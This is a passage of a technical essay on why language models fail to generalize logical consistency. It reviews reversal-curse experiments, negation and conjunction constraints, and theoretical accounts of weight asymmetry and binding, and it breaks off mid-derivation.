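# When Training for Consistency Does Not Generalize: The Reversal Curse, Negation and Coherence Learned from Samples

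## Coherence as a set of constraints, and training on a sample of them

Large language models learn many facts from text, but they do not always learn what follows from those facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on made-up statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not produce A when asked about B, although the two directions are logically equivalent. This failure is now called the reversal curse. Models make related errors with negation, where they may answer yes to both a statement and its opposite, and with chained facts, where they may accept both steps of a short argument but reject the conclusion.

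These lapses bear on the idea of training an AI system until its beliefs fit together, using examples of the logical and probabilistic conditions that beliefs ought to meet. Nobody can train it on all of those conditions, so the idea depends on how far learning extends beyond the examples. Researchers have measured this directly in the case of the reversal curse.

### Four constraints

A *constraint* is a condition that links the answers to two or more questions. A set of beliefs or preferences is *coherent* when it satisfies every logical and probabilistic constraint that applies to it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) write a constraint as a relation R among questions and a condition S that the probabilities F given to those questions must meet whenever R holds.

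R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

Filling in particular questions for x₁ to xₙ yields one instance of the constraint. Four constraints will do most of the work here.

Identity is symmetric: if A is the same thing as B, then B is the same thing as A, so both statements should get the same probability. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" states an identity and can be reversed. But the word "is" can also place one class inside another, as in "a robin is a bird", which cannot be reversed. Other relations can be reversed only with a change of wording, as when "A is the parent of B" becomes "B is the child of A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) pairs each relation with its inverse, so that a model gets no credit for merely swapping the names.

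The negation constraint is that P(X) + P(not X) = 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to "the claim is supported" and 0.6 to "the claim is not ...". Anyone who buys both bets at those prices pays 1.30, and exactly one bet pays out 1.00, so they lose 0.30 whether or not the claim is supported.

Contraposition is the rule that "if X then Y" is equivalent to "if not Y then not X". If everything made of iron is metal, then whatever is not metal is not iron. The equivalence holds for strict rules but fails for rules of thumb. Suppose a workshop holds 100 parts, 10 of them steel, and that 9 of the steel parts and 89 of the others are red. A steel part is red with probability 0.9. Only two parts are not red, and one of those is steel, so a part that is not red is not steel with probability 0.5. A system that gave both conditionals the same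 probability would be making a mistake.

The conjunction "X and Y" can be no more probable than either X or Y alone, and its probability can be no lower than P(X) + P(Y) − 1. If P(X) = 0.8 and P(Y) = 0.7, the probability of both must lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

Beliefs can be coherent but false. A person who is certain that the Moon is hollow, and certain that it is not solid, satisfies the negation constraint. A respondent can also pass one kind of check and still be incoherent. Answering 0.5 to everything passes every negation check, but gives three mutually exclusive options a total probability of 1.5, more than the maximum of 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) note in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that such constant answers violate the identities they use to measure coherence.

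### Why train, and why on a sample

A system could check its answers against the constraints before every decision, but each check requires asking more questions while someone waits for the answer. With training, the developer does this work once, and the network afterwards answers "without any overhead", as *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) puts it when discussing the same trade-off in statistics.

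In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system of this kind called Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. They want those probabilities to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating an initial set of probabilities on all the data. They describe the training as driven by "the removal of epistemic inconsistencies". The Predictor can answer directly, which they expect to be fast but "potentially incoherent", or more slowly, by averaging over intermediate statements that a second component suggests. An earlier paper on the same design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes the exact answer as an average over all possible theories, each weighted by its probability. A network would learn to approximate this average without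 computing it each time.

The number of constraints such training would have to cover grows much faster than the number of propositions. With 1,000 propositions, there are 1,000 negation checks, because each proposition has one negation. A conjunction check needs a pair of propositions, and there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A check on a chain of implications (if X then Y, if Y then Z, so if X then Z) needs a triple, and there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples, before counting the different orders in which the same three propositions can form a chain. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that checking chains takes time proportional to the cube of the number of propositions, and that listing every combination of answers takes exponential space. For 1,000 yes-or-no propositions, the number of combinations has 302 digits.

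A computer could check all 166 million triples of 1,000 propositions, but 1,000 propositions is a very small set of beliefs. A million propositions give about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, which would take more than 5,000 years to check at a million per second.

Skipping the larger groups can miss inconsistencies, because three beliefs can conflict even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each vote yes or no, and a system is certain that Ann and Bob voted differently, that Bob and Cal did, and that Ann and Cal did. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't, because with only two possible votes at least two of the people must have voted the same way.

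So developers must work with *sampled constraints*, the limited set of instances they use to train or check a system. Paleka and colleagues' evaluation, for example, covered ten kinds of constraint, with 500 instances each for most of the models they tested. Where an instance combined separate questions, they had a language model score 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the top 200. This avoided combining unrelated questions, such as one about the value of SpaceX and one about the rice harvest in Sri Lanka. That is a sensible way to get readable questions, but the resulting sample contains few instances that link distant topics. A system trained on such a sample would get little practice in keeping its beliefs about those topics consistent with each other.

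### What next-token prediction trains, and what it leaves out

Language models begin with *pretraining* on a very large body of text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *autoregressive* model then learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text w₁, …, wₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the loss

L = −Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

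which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually came next.

Each term in that sum concerns one continuation of one passage, so no term compares the model's answers to two different questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A text may teach a model that "alcohol" is a good way to finish "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but nothing in the loss makes "alcohol" a bad way to finish "When driving, it is safe to drink". If the model gets both right, either other text happened to help or the training generalized.

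Richardson and colleagues then tested twelve pretrained models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, on pairs in which a completion should fit either a sentence or its negation but not both. The models met this condition better than chance on only 16 to 23 percent of examples. The exact figures depend on how one turns token probabilities into judgments of what fits, although they changed little across the settings tried. The models were also fairly small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

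Larger systems with further training do much better on simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put 1,590 questions to each of seven recent models. When he asked separately about each of several exclusive possibilities, the answers typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. He also tested a more demanding constraint, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one of Potash's items, X is the claim that a textile plant will close, and z is whether a certain newspaper is careful or careless, which the model has to judge from the newspaper's record. The correct probability is 0.258 that the newspaper is careful and 0.742 that it is careless. The probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the direct answer should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two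 percentage points of the sums calculated from their other answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by about three times as much as Opus on Potash's scale, and some of its inconsistencies remained when he reworded the question. A model can be nearly perfect on one constraint and unreliable on another. We can't tell why from Potash's results, since nobody outside the companies knows which constraints were in the models' training data.

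To find that out, researchers need to control what a model learns. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing a pretrained model's training on a much smaller set of texts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for 200 to 1,000 steps on invented facts, so that the model could not have known the answers beforehand. Many of these facts were about invented things, as in the training sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon".

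Fine-tuning puts a fact *in the weights*. It changes the parameters, and the model must later recall the fact from a prompt that does not contain it. The alternative is to supply the fact *in context*, by writing it into the prompt with the question, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning on a set of documents in one condition and pasting all or a large part of them into the prompt in the other. The difference is large for reversals. Berglund and colleagues report that models which fail to reverse a fact in the weights can reverse one in context. The failures discussed here involve facts in the weights. Coherence training would also have to work on facts in the weights, because a system that answers directly will not have the related beliefs in its prompt.

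### Four kinds of transfer

"Generalization" is too broad a term here, so it helps to separate four things that a model might be able to do after training. The same made-up fact will serve as an example for all four: Ilse Varnholt is the designer of the Quennell Bridge.

A model shows *rewording transfer* when it succeeds on a new phrasing of a trained fact that keeps the order used in training. It shows *form transfer* when it succeeds on a logically equivalent form of a trained fact, although the training under study showed no fact in both forms. It shows *instance transfer* when it succeeds on the untrained form of a fact after training on other facts in both forms. It shows *rule transfer* when it succeeds on one kind of constraint after training on a different kind.

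| Transfer | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Ilse Varnholt is the designer of the Quennell Bridge" | "Which bridge did Ilse Varnholt design?" |
| Form | The same sentence, plus other facts, each in one order only | "Who designed the Quennell Bridge?" |
| Instance | The same sentence, plus other facts in both orders | "Who designed the Quennell Bridge?" |
| Rule | The Varnholt fact and others in both orders, with no negated statements | Do the probabilities of "Varnholt designed the bridge" and "Varnholt did not design the bridge" sum to 1? |

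Form transfer and instance transfer are tested with the same question and differ only in which other facts the training set contains, so one has to look at the whole training set to know which of them an experiment measured. Berglund and colleagues' main experiment tested instance transfer, because alongside the facts they tested, they included other facts in both orders, hoping the model would notice the pattern. The simple reversal test of Lampinen and colleagues, with a hundred comparisons such as the one about femp and glon, has no such helper facts, so it measures form transfer. The protocol in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) instead shows most facts in both directions and holds back the reverse of a few for the test.

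Transfer counts as rule transfer only if it reaches a new kind of constraint, and a new topic is not enough. If a model learns to reverse facts about bridges and then reverses a fact about composers, that is still instance transfer, though to a less similar instance. For rule transfer, the model would also have to get negation right after training only on reversals.

"No fact in both forms" can describe only the training under study, because a pretrained model has already read many real facts in both orders, sometimes within a single document. Berglund and colleagues say they expect their models to have met the pattern before fine-tuning. This makes a failure of form transfer more striking and a success harder to interpret, since the success may come from pretraining. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, avoid the problem by training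 small models from scratch on invented family trees. Some trees state each relation in both directions and others in only one, and the two kinds of tree share no names, so the experimenters know every example of a reversal that the models saw.

A system trained toward coherence on sampled constraints would need rewording transfer because the sample contains only one phrasing of each question. It would need instance transfer to get from the negations and conjunctions in the sample to the far larger number outside it, and rule transfer for any kind of constraint its developers left out. Which of these kinds of transfer happen, and under what conditions?

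## The reversal curse: what was tested and what was found

In the earliest experiments on the reversal curse, models handled new phrasings of a trained fact well but failed almost completely when the question reversed the order of the fact. They failed even when they had been trained on other facts in both orders.

### Invented facts in one order

For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then paired the names with the descriptions at random. One resulting sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each description fits only one person, so the answer to "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" follows from the sentence.

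The celebrities fell into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, and in the second, the description always came first. Facts about the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact had 30 phrasings per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents (900 + 900 + 1,800).

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on this collection and tested each one-order fact with ten new prompts. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when the description came first in both the training sentences and the prompt. It gave the right description 50.0 percent of the time when the name came first in both. The second score is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name. Both scores measure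 rewording transfer. When the prompt reversed the trained order, accuracy was 0.1 percent for the description-first facts and 0.0 percent for the name-first facts.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, because training might have made the correct name more likely without making it the model's top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the models the descriptions from the name-first group and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. Across four model sizes with three training runs each, none of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, so the models had learned nothing detectable about which name belonged to which description. In 11 of the 12, the random name was slightly more likely on average. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random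 one, or roughly one chance in 35,000 against one in 29,000.

The models failed this test of instance transfer even after training on the 30 facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues also tried a larger version with 100 facts in both orders, 100 phrasings of each and 40,000 documents in all. They used the smallest GPT-3 model for this version, and it again scored zero in reverse. Other training settings did not help, and neither did switching to Llama-1, a family of models from Meta.

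A further experiment used instructions and gave the models more help of the same kind. Each item paired a question with an answer, such as a question about a favorite childhood book with "Charlotte's Web". Some models were trained on instructions that put the question first ("answer this question with that reply"), and others on instructions that put the reply first ("give that reply when you see this question"). At test time, every model saw a question and had to reply as instructed.

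There were 1,100 pairs, and for 1,000 of them the training data also contained an example of the question followed by its answer. A model trained on the reply-first instructions therefore saw 1,000 pairs in both orders and was tested on the other 100. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on these 100 after question-first instructions, but below 7 percent after reply-first ones. Berglund and colleagues attribute the 7 percent to chance, since a model can sometimes give the right reply by picking one that suits the topic of the question. More training on the reply-first instructions did not help, and accuracy fluctuated between 0 and 7 percent.

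### Does the effect extend to pretraining?

All of these models had finished pretraining before they were trained on the invented facts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial sentences might teach a model more narrowly than pretraining does. Two other groups published evidence on this in 2023, using very different methods.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography opened with the person's name and gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer, in one sentence each. For half of the people, the training data also included questions that gave facts and asked for the name, along with the answers. Allen-Zhu and Li then asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half. The easiest version gave all six facts and asked only for the first name, and the models' accuracy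 was close to zero. Guessing at random among the 400 possible first names would give an accuracy of 0.25%.

The models had learned the biographies. Some training sets contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled. Models pretrained on such a set and then fine-tuned on sample questions answered forward questions, such as where a person was born, with an average accuracy above 96 percent. When Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name to the end of the biography, after the facts, accuracy on the same questions asking for a name improved, which showed that the questions were answerable and that the order of the training text made the difference. This was no longer a test of reversal, however, because the model had now seen the facts before the name.

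This was also a much larger test of instance transfer, with 50,000 people whose facts the models saw in both directions. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result with 5 million people and larger models of three designs. They conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", which goes further than their evidence. A model that fails after training on one kind of data, even a very large set, might still learn to reverse facts from a different mix of examples.

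Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, studied models after ordinary pretraining, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's probability for a given answer would change if a particular text had more weight in its training. They could score many texts this way without retraining the model.

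Grosse and colleagues noticed in real training data that the texts that did most to make "George Washington" a likely completion of "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test the effect of word order, they wrote sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much each would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name scored high regardless of wording, while sentences that began with the name scored much lower. Deleting the presidency from one of these name-first sentences didn't change its score, so its influence came only from the words "Zorald Pfaff".

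The same pattern appeared in translation. When a model translated from English to Mandarin, the most helpful training texts mostly had English followed by Mandarin. In one example, swapping the two languages reduced a text's score from 0.116 to 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.020 for a text with the Mandarin alone.

Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes near the end of training, and Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to generalize across word orders in a way this method cannot detect. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment does not need this approximation, but the biographies it uses are far more uniform than ordinary text. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the problem is not limited to fine-tuning.

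### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its own training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified 79 percent of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 ten times to name a child of the parent and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33 percent of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

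The 79 percent is a share of all the parents, about 2,000 people, while the 33 percent is a share of only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right from child to parent. So GPT-4 could not reverse about two-thirds of the facts it could state in that direction. But the sample left out any fact that GPT-4 knew only from parent to child, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the parent-to-child direction.

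Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative, mainly because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They guess that few texts mention the parent before the celebrity, in which case the reversal curse would explain the result. But OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which might have made it refuse some questions. So they repeated the test on Llama-1 models without that training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Small changes to the prompt could also raise the scores. Another difficulty is that Tom Cruise is far more famous than his mother. The training data probably contains much more about him, so his name may simply be a better cue.

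Allen-Zhu and Li give a starker example from GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 percent of the time. This shows a strong *order bias*: what the model can recall depends on the order of the text in its training data. The gap is not a failure of logic, because a sentence in a novel does not imply the one before it.

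People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as extreme as the complete failure in their experiment with invented celebrities.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Berglund and colleagues tested reversal in context by putting each invented fact into the prompt in one order, with three worked examples, and asking for it in the other order. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100 percent in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67 percent in one of them. The models could therefore understand the questions and reverse a fact stated in the prompt, but training on the same sentence did not enable them to produce the reversed fact.

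The format of the question also matters. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. They left out the group that appeared in both orders, so they measured form transfer. They asked each question both in open form and with four options, and scored the open answers by how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

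| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. But when given four options to choose from, they did about as well in reverse as in the trained order, as long as the training sentences put the name first. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person, but have trouble recalling the name.

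But a model can choose the right name here without reversing anything. The options supply four names, and the model has learned to go from names to descriptions, so it can recall each person's description and see which one matches the question. Lin and colleagues' evidence suggests that this is what happens. When they told the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, between 70 and 100 percent of the facts began with a name, depending on the model and the type of question. The models did this with real celebrities too. So these models could score well on a multiple-choice consistency check for reversal even though they cannot produce the name when asked directly.

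The same habit would explain the strange results for description-first facts. The models usually gave the right name when asked an open question about who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but did little better than guessing when they had to pick it from four options. A model that starts from the names has trouble using these facts because it never learned to go from the name to the description. One model had trained on the sentence naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the other options, and chose him.

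Lin and colleagues tried to remove this tendency by adding a second set of celebrities to the training data, with the description first, along with multiple-choice questions about them and the correct answers. The models learned to answer new questions about the added celebrities but stayed close to chance on questions about the original ones. Increasing the training from 3 passes through the data to 20 did not help. The results held for a 70-billion-parameter model, but Lin and colleagues did not show that the most capable commercial models of the time had the same tendency.

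### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. The best recent evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a question "direct" if its answer came second in the passage and "reverse" if its answer came first. If a passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks for the club and the reverse question asks for the band.

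The researchers tested only facts that a model had evidently stored, which they checked by giving it the Wikipedia text up to the missing answer. When GPT-5 had to answer immediately, it recalled 82.9 percent of these facts from direct questions and 74 percent from reverse ones. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could write out its reasoning before answering, its score rose by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

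GPT-5's score of 74 percent does not show that it has overcome the reversal curse, since these are real facts and its training data probably stated many of them in both orders. The selection of facts also introduces some bias, because the test for whether a model had stored a fact asked about it in the direct order. This bias could explain only part of GPT-5's gap, since the strongest models passed that test on 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

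Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models had options to choose from. They conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble retrieving it. As with Lin and colleagues' results, though, the model could be going through the options and recalling each fact in the order it was learned.

Thinking may work similarly, by letting a model suggest possible answers and check each one in the familiar order. Allen-Zhu and Li observed GPT-4 using another workaround to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. Such workarounds can produce consistent answers, but they require the extra computation that training for coherence should avoid.

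No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with invented celebrities on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Researchers working with models they can train themselves still treat the problem as unsolved. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, describe it as a basic failure of generalization in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. They claim that their design is the first to overcome it without specially prepared data or a change to which tokens the model can see. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, also from 2026, reports that models trained by filling in hidden words can learn to answer in reverse, but only if the training makes them predict the name that the reversed question asks for.

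## Why learning one direction leaves the other unlearned

A model with a single weight matrix can produce the reversal curse, and it is small enough that we can work through one training step by hand.

### One training step, worked through

Take a model that sees one token and predicts the next. Each token has a vector, such as a for token A, and the model multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get a score for every possible next token:

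z = Wa

To turn the scores into probabilities p, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The loss on the training text "A then B" is −log p(B). Its derivative with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is a list with 1 in the place for B and 0 everywhere else. Since z = Wa, the gradient with respect to the weights is

∂L/∂W = (p − y)aᵀ

Training subtracts this matrix from W after multiplying it by a small number η, the learning rate. The scores after B are Wb, so the step changes them by

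−η(p − y)(a·b)

If the token vectors are orthogonal, a·b is zero and the scores after B stay exactly as they were.

Suppose there are three tokens, with a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The columns of W then hold the scores after A, after B and after C. If every weight starts at zero, every probability starts at 1/3, and p − y is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). One step with η = 1 gives these scores:

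| Next token | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A has risen from 0.333 to 0.576. After B, all three tokens still have a probability of 0.333. A thousand such steps would raise the probability of B after A to about 0.999 but would not change the second column, where the model would have to store the reversed fact.

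Adding other facts in both orders does not help, because training on "C then D" and "D then C" changes the columns for C and D, and the column for B changes only if a training example has B as its input. Instance transfer therefore fails in this model for the same reason as form transfer.

In real models, token vectors overlap. Suppose all three vectors have length 1 and a·b is 0.1. A tenth of the change in the scores after A then also applies to the scores after B. The update raises the score of B and lowers the others, so the score of A after B falls by 0.033 and its probability drops from 0.333 to 0.322. The model becomes slightly more likely to follow B with another B.

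### Two proofs of asymmetry

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the same thing happens in two somewhat more realistic models. The first, which they call bilinear, scores y after x as xᵀΘy, where Θ is the weight matrix and the token vectors are random. Long random vectors are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. The training data consists of pairs, such as an author and a book, and all but one appear in both orders. The test is the missing order of the remaining pair, so the theorem is about instance transfer.

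Zhu and colleagues track two losses during training, the ordinary training loss and the reverse loss, which is the loss on the missing order. They prove that with high probability

(reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

Here ε can be any number between 0 and 1, provided the token vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, when the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93 percent of its starting value.

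For ten pairs and a vocabulary of 20 tokens, the proof requires vectors of more than 10 quadrillion numbers each. Zhu and colleagues report that in practice vectors whose length is on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size are enough, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the scale at which the effect appears.

A more serious limitation is that the token vectors never change. The theorem also covers a model that starts from pretrained weights, as long as the new facts start out close to equally likely, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model that has already learned reversal would fail to extend it to new facts. But in a bilinear model, a training step's effect on other predictions depends only on the current probabilities and the fixed token vectors, so earlier training cannot change how learning a new fact affects them. In a real network, pretraining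 shapes the token vectors and all the layers above them, so it could change these effects.

Their second model is a one-layer transformer. It is trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", in which the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Some pairs again appear in both orders and the rest in only one. A transformer uses attention to set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. In this model the last token cannot attend to itself, so in the prompt "A →" all the attention goes to A. The scores for the next token then come only from the row for A in a matrix. Training on "A → B" raises the entry from A to B but leaves the entry from B to A unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry.

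The probability of each trained answer provably approaches 1, while the probability of the reversed answer never exceeds 1/M, the chance of guessing it at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, M is much larger than 100, and the learning rate is below 1 but not extremely small.

The result depends largely on two simplifications. First, the arrow gets no attention, so the model makes the same prediction after "A →" as after "A ←". It therefore cannot use the pairs that appear in both orders to learn that one arrow undoes the other. Second, the proof treats every entry of the matrix as a separate weight. In an actual transformer, that matrix is a product of smaller ones, including the token vectors, so changing one entry can change others.

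Zhu and colleagues expected these links between entries to be weak, and tested this by training a 24-layer network of the GPT-2 design from scratch. The vocabulary had 800 tokens, with one token per entity, and the training data contained 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. Across ten runs, the network learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 missing sentences. When prompted with single entities, it gave large scores to trained directions and scores close to zero to the untrained direction of the 60 pairs. So the asymmetry also occurs in networks with more than one layer, at least with this amount of data.

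The argument extends to chains. A model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences may not learn "A → C", even though it follows from the other two. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity. They prove that in a one-layer transformer, under assumptions of the same kind, the probabilities of both steps can approach 1 while the probability of C as a direct answer about A is at most 1/M. In the three-token example, the training step on "A then B" lowered the probability of C after A from 0.333 to 0.212, and training on "B then C" would change only the column for B. A model that writes out the intermediate step avoids the problem because it has learned both the link from A to B and the link from B to C. A model may also learn the direct link if a single training text contains both steps. Experiments on larger models have found similar trouble with chained facts.

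### The empty block

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a related theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, without treating each weight as separate. In their one-layer transformer, training adjusts two smaller matrices whose product is the weight matrix, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. Every fact passes through W_O, so a training step on one fact can also shift the scores after other names.

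This theorem is about form transfer, because the training facts have the form "Alice's husband is Bob" and appear in only one order. Two helpful features are built into the model. It always gives half its attention to the relation, and the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". Ma and colleagues justify the choice of opposite vectors by noting that relations in trained models often correspond to directions in vector space, so inverse relations might point opposite ways.

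Many different matrices would fit the training facts perfectly. To determine which of them training produces, Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier result about gradient descent. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights keep growing, and their proportions approach those of a matrix W that scores every correct answer at least one point above every wrong answer and has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices that do so. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimizing it favors simple matrices.

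With forward facts alone, the best solution has only zeros in the block of weights that leads from husbands to wives. Answering a reverse query requires nonzero weights in this block, but they would increase the norm without helping to fit any training example. When prompted for Bob's wife, the model therefore gives Alice the same score as every other wife in the data. In the proof's solution, the built-in relation vector makes the wives score above the husbands, so the model would name one of the wives, but not Alice in particular. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

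The theorem requires at least two couples, fixed attention, a separate orthogonal vector for every name, and an optimization problem with only one best solution. Ma and colleagues assume this last condition without proof. The theorem describes the best solution, but the earlier result guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for optimality. When Ma and colleagues trained the one-layer model on ten pairs, the weights still matched the prediction. They also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. Its training loss fell to zero, but its accuracy on reversed questions stayed at zero.

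A one-layer transformer can still hold a reversed fact. Ma and colleagues prove that the same model gives Alice the highest score if the training data also includes sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which is the basis of the remedy they propose. The first theorem rules out only learning the reversal from forward facts alone, under these assumptions.

### A rival explanation: binding

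Wang and Sun think weight asymmetry is not the underlying cause. They begin with an experiment in which ordinary transformers, trained with a standard loss, did learn to reverse. Instead of using names, they gave each person and each relation one learnable vector, and the model chose its answer from among those same vectors. There were six relations with their inverses and two groups of people. The model saw facts about the first group in both directions and facts about the second group in one direction, chosen at random. It was then tested on the missing direction, which measured instance transfer.

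Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing among thousands of entities scores close to 0. One-layer models scored 0.82 when the first group had 2,500 entities and 0.96 when it had 100,000. Networks with up to 18 layers did about as well. Wang and Sun report each model's best score at any point in three million training steps, which inflates the results somewhat but can hardly explain a score of 0.96.

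They then gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary transformers trained on these names got 0.0 percent of the reversed facts right. Changing the network's depth did not help, nor did using the same token vectors for input and output.

Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse has two causes. They call the first *inconsistency*. When a sentence begins with Mary Stone, the network's lower layers combine "Mary" and "Stone" into a representation of her. When she is the answer, the upper layers form a representation from which the model can produce "Mary" and then "Stone". Nothing in training requires the two representations to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer may not affect its predictions when she is the subject. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists call the general difficulty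 of joining information held in separate representations the binding problem.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared vector matters. Let u be the vector for Tom, v the vector for Mary and R a matrix for "wife", so that the score for Mary as Tom's wife is vᵀRu. Training on this fact moves v in the direction of Ru. Suppose the model has already learned from other couples that the matrix for "husband" is close to Rᵀ. The score for Tom as Mary's husband is then approximately uᵀRᵀv, so the same step raises it by an amount roughly proportional to the squared length of Ru. This happens because Mary has the same vector in both roles and the facts about other couples have shaped the relation matrices. The models in the proofs by Zhu and colleagues cannot learn the reverse fact this way, because their token vectors either stay fixed or have no separate role in training.

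The second cause is *entanglement*. The model builds its representations of different people out of shared weights, so learning about one person disturbs the others. Suppose a layer builds the representation of concept 1 from hidden activations α, and that of concept 2 from activations β. Wang and Sun work out how the representation of concept 1 moves in a training step that involves both, if the activations themselves stay fixed:

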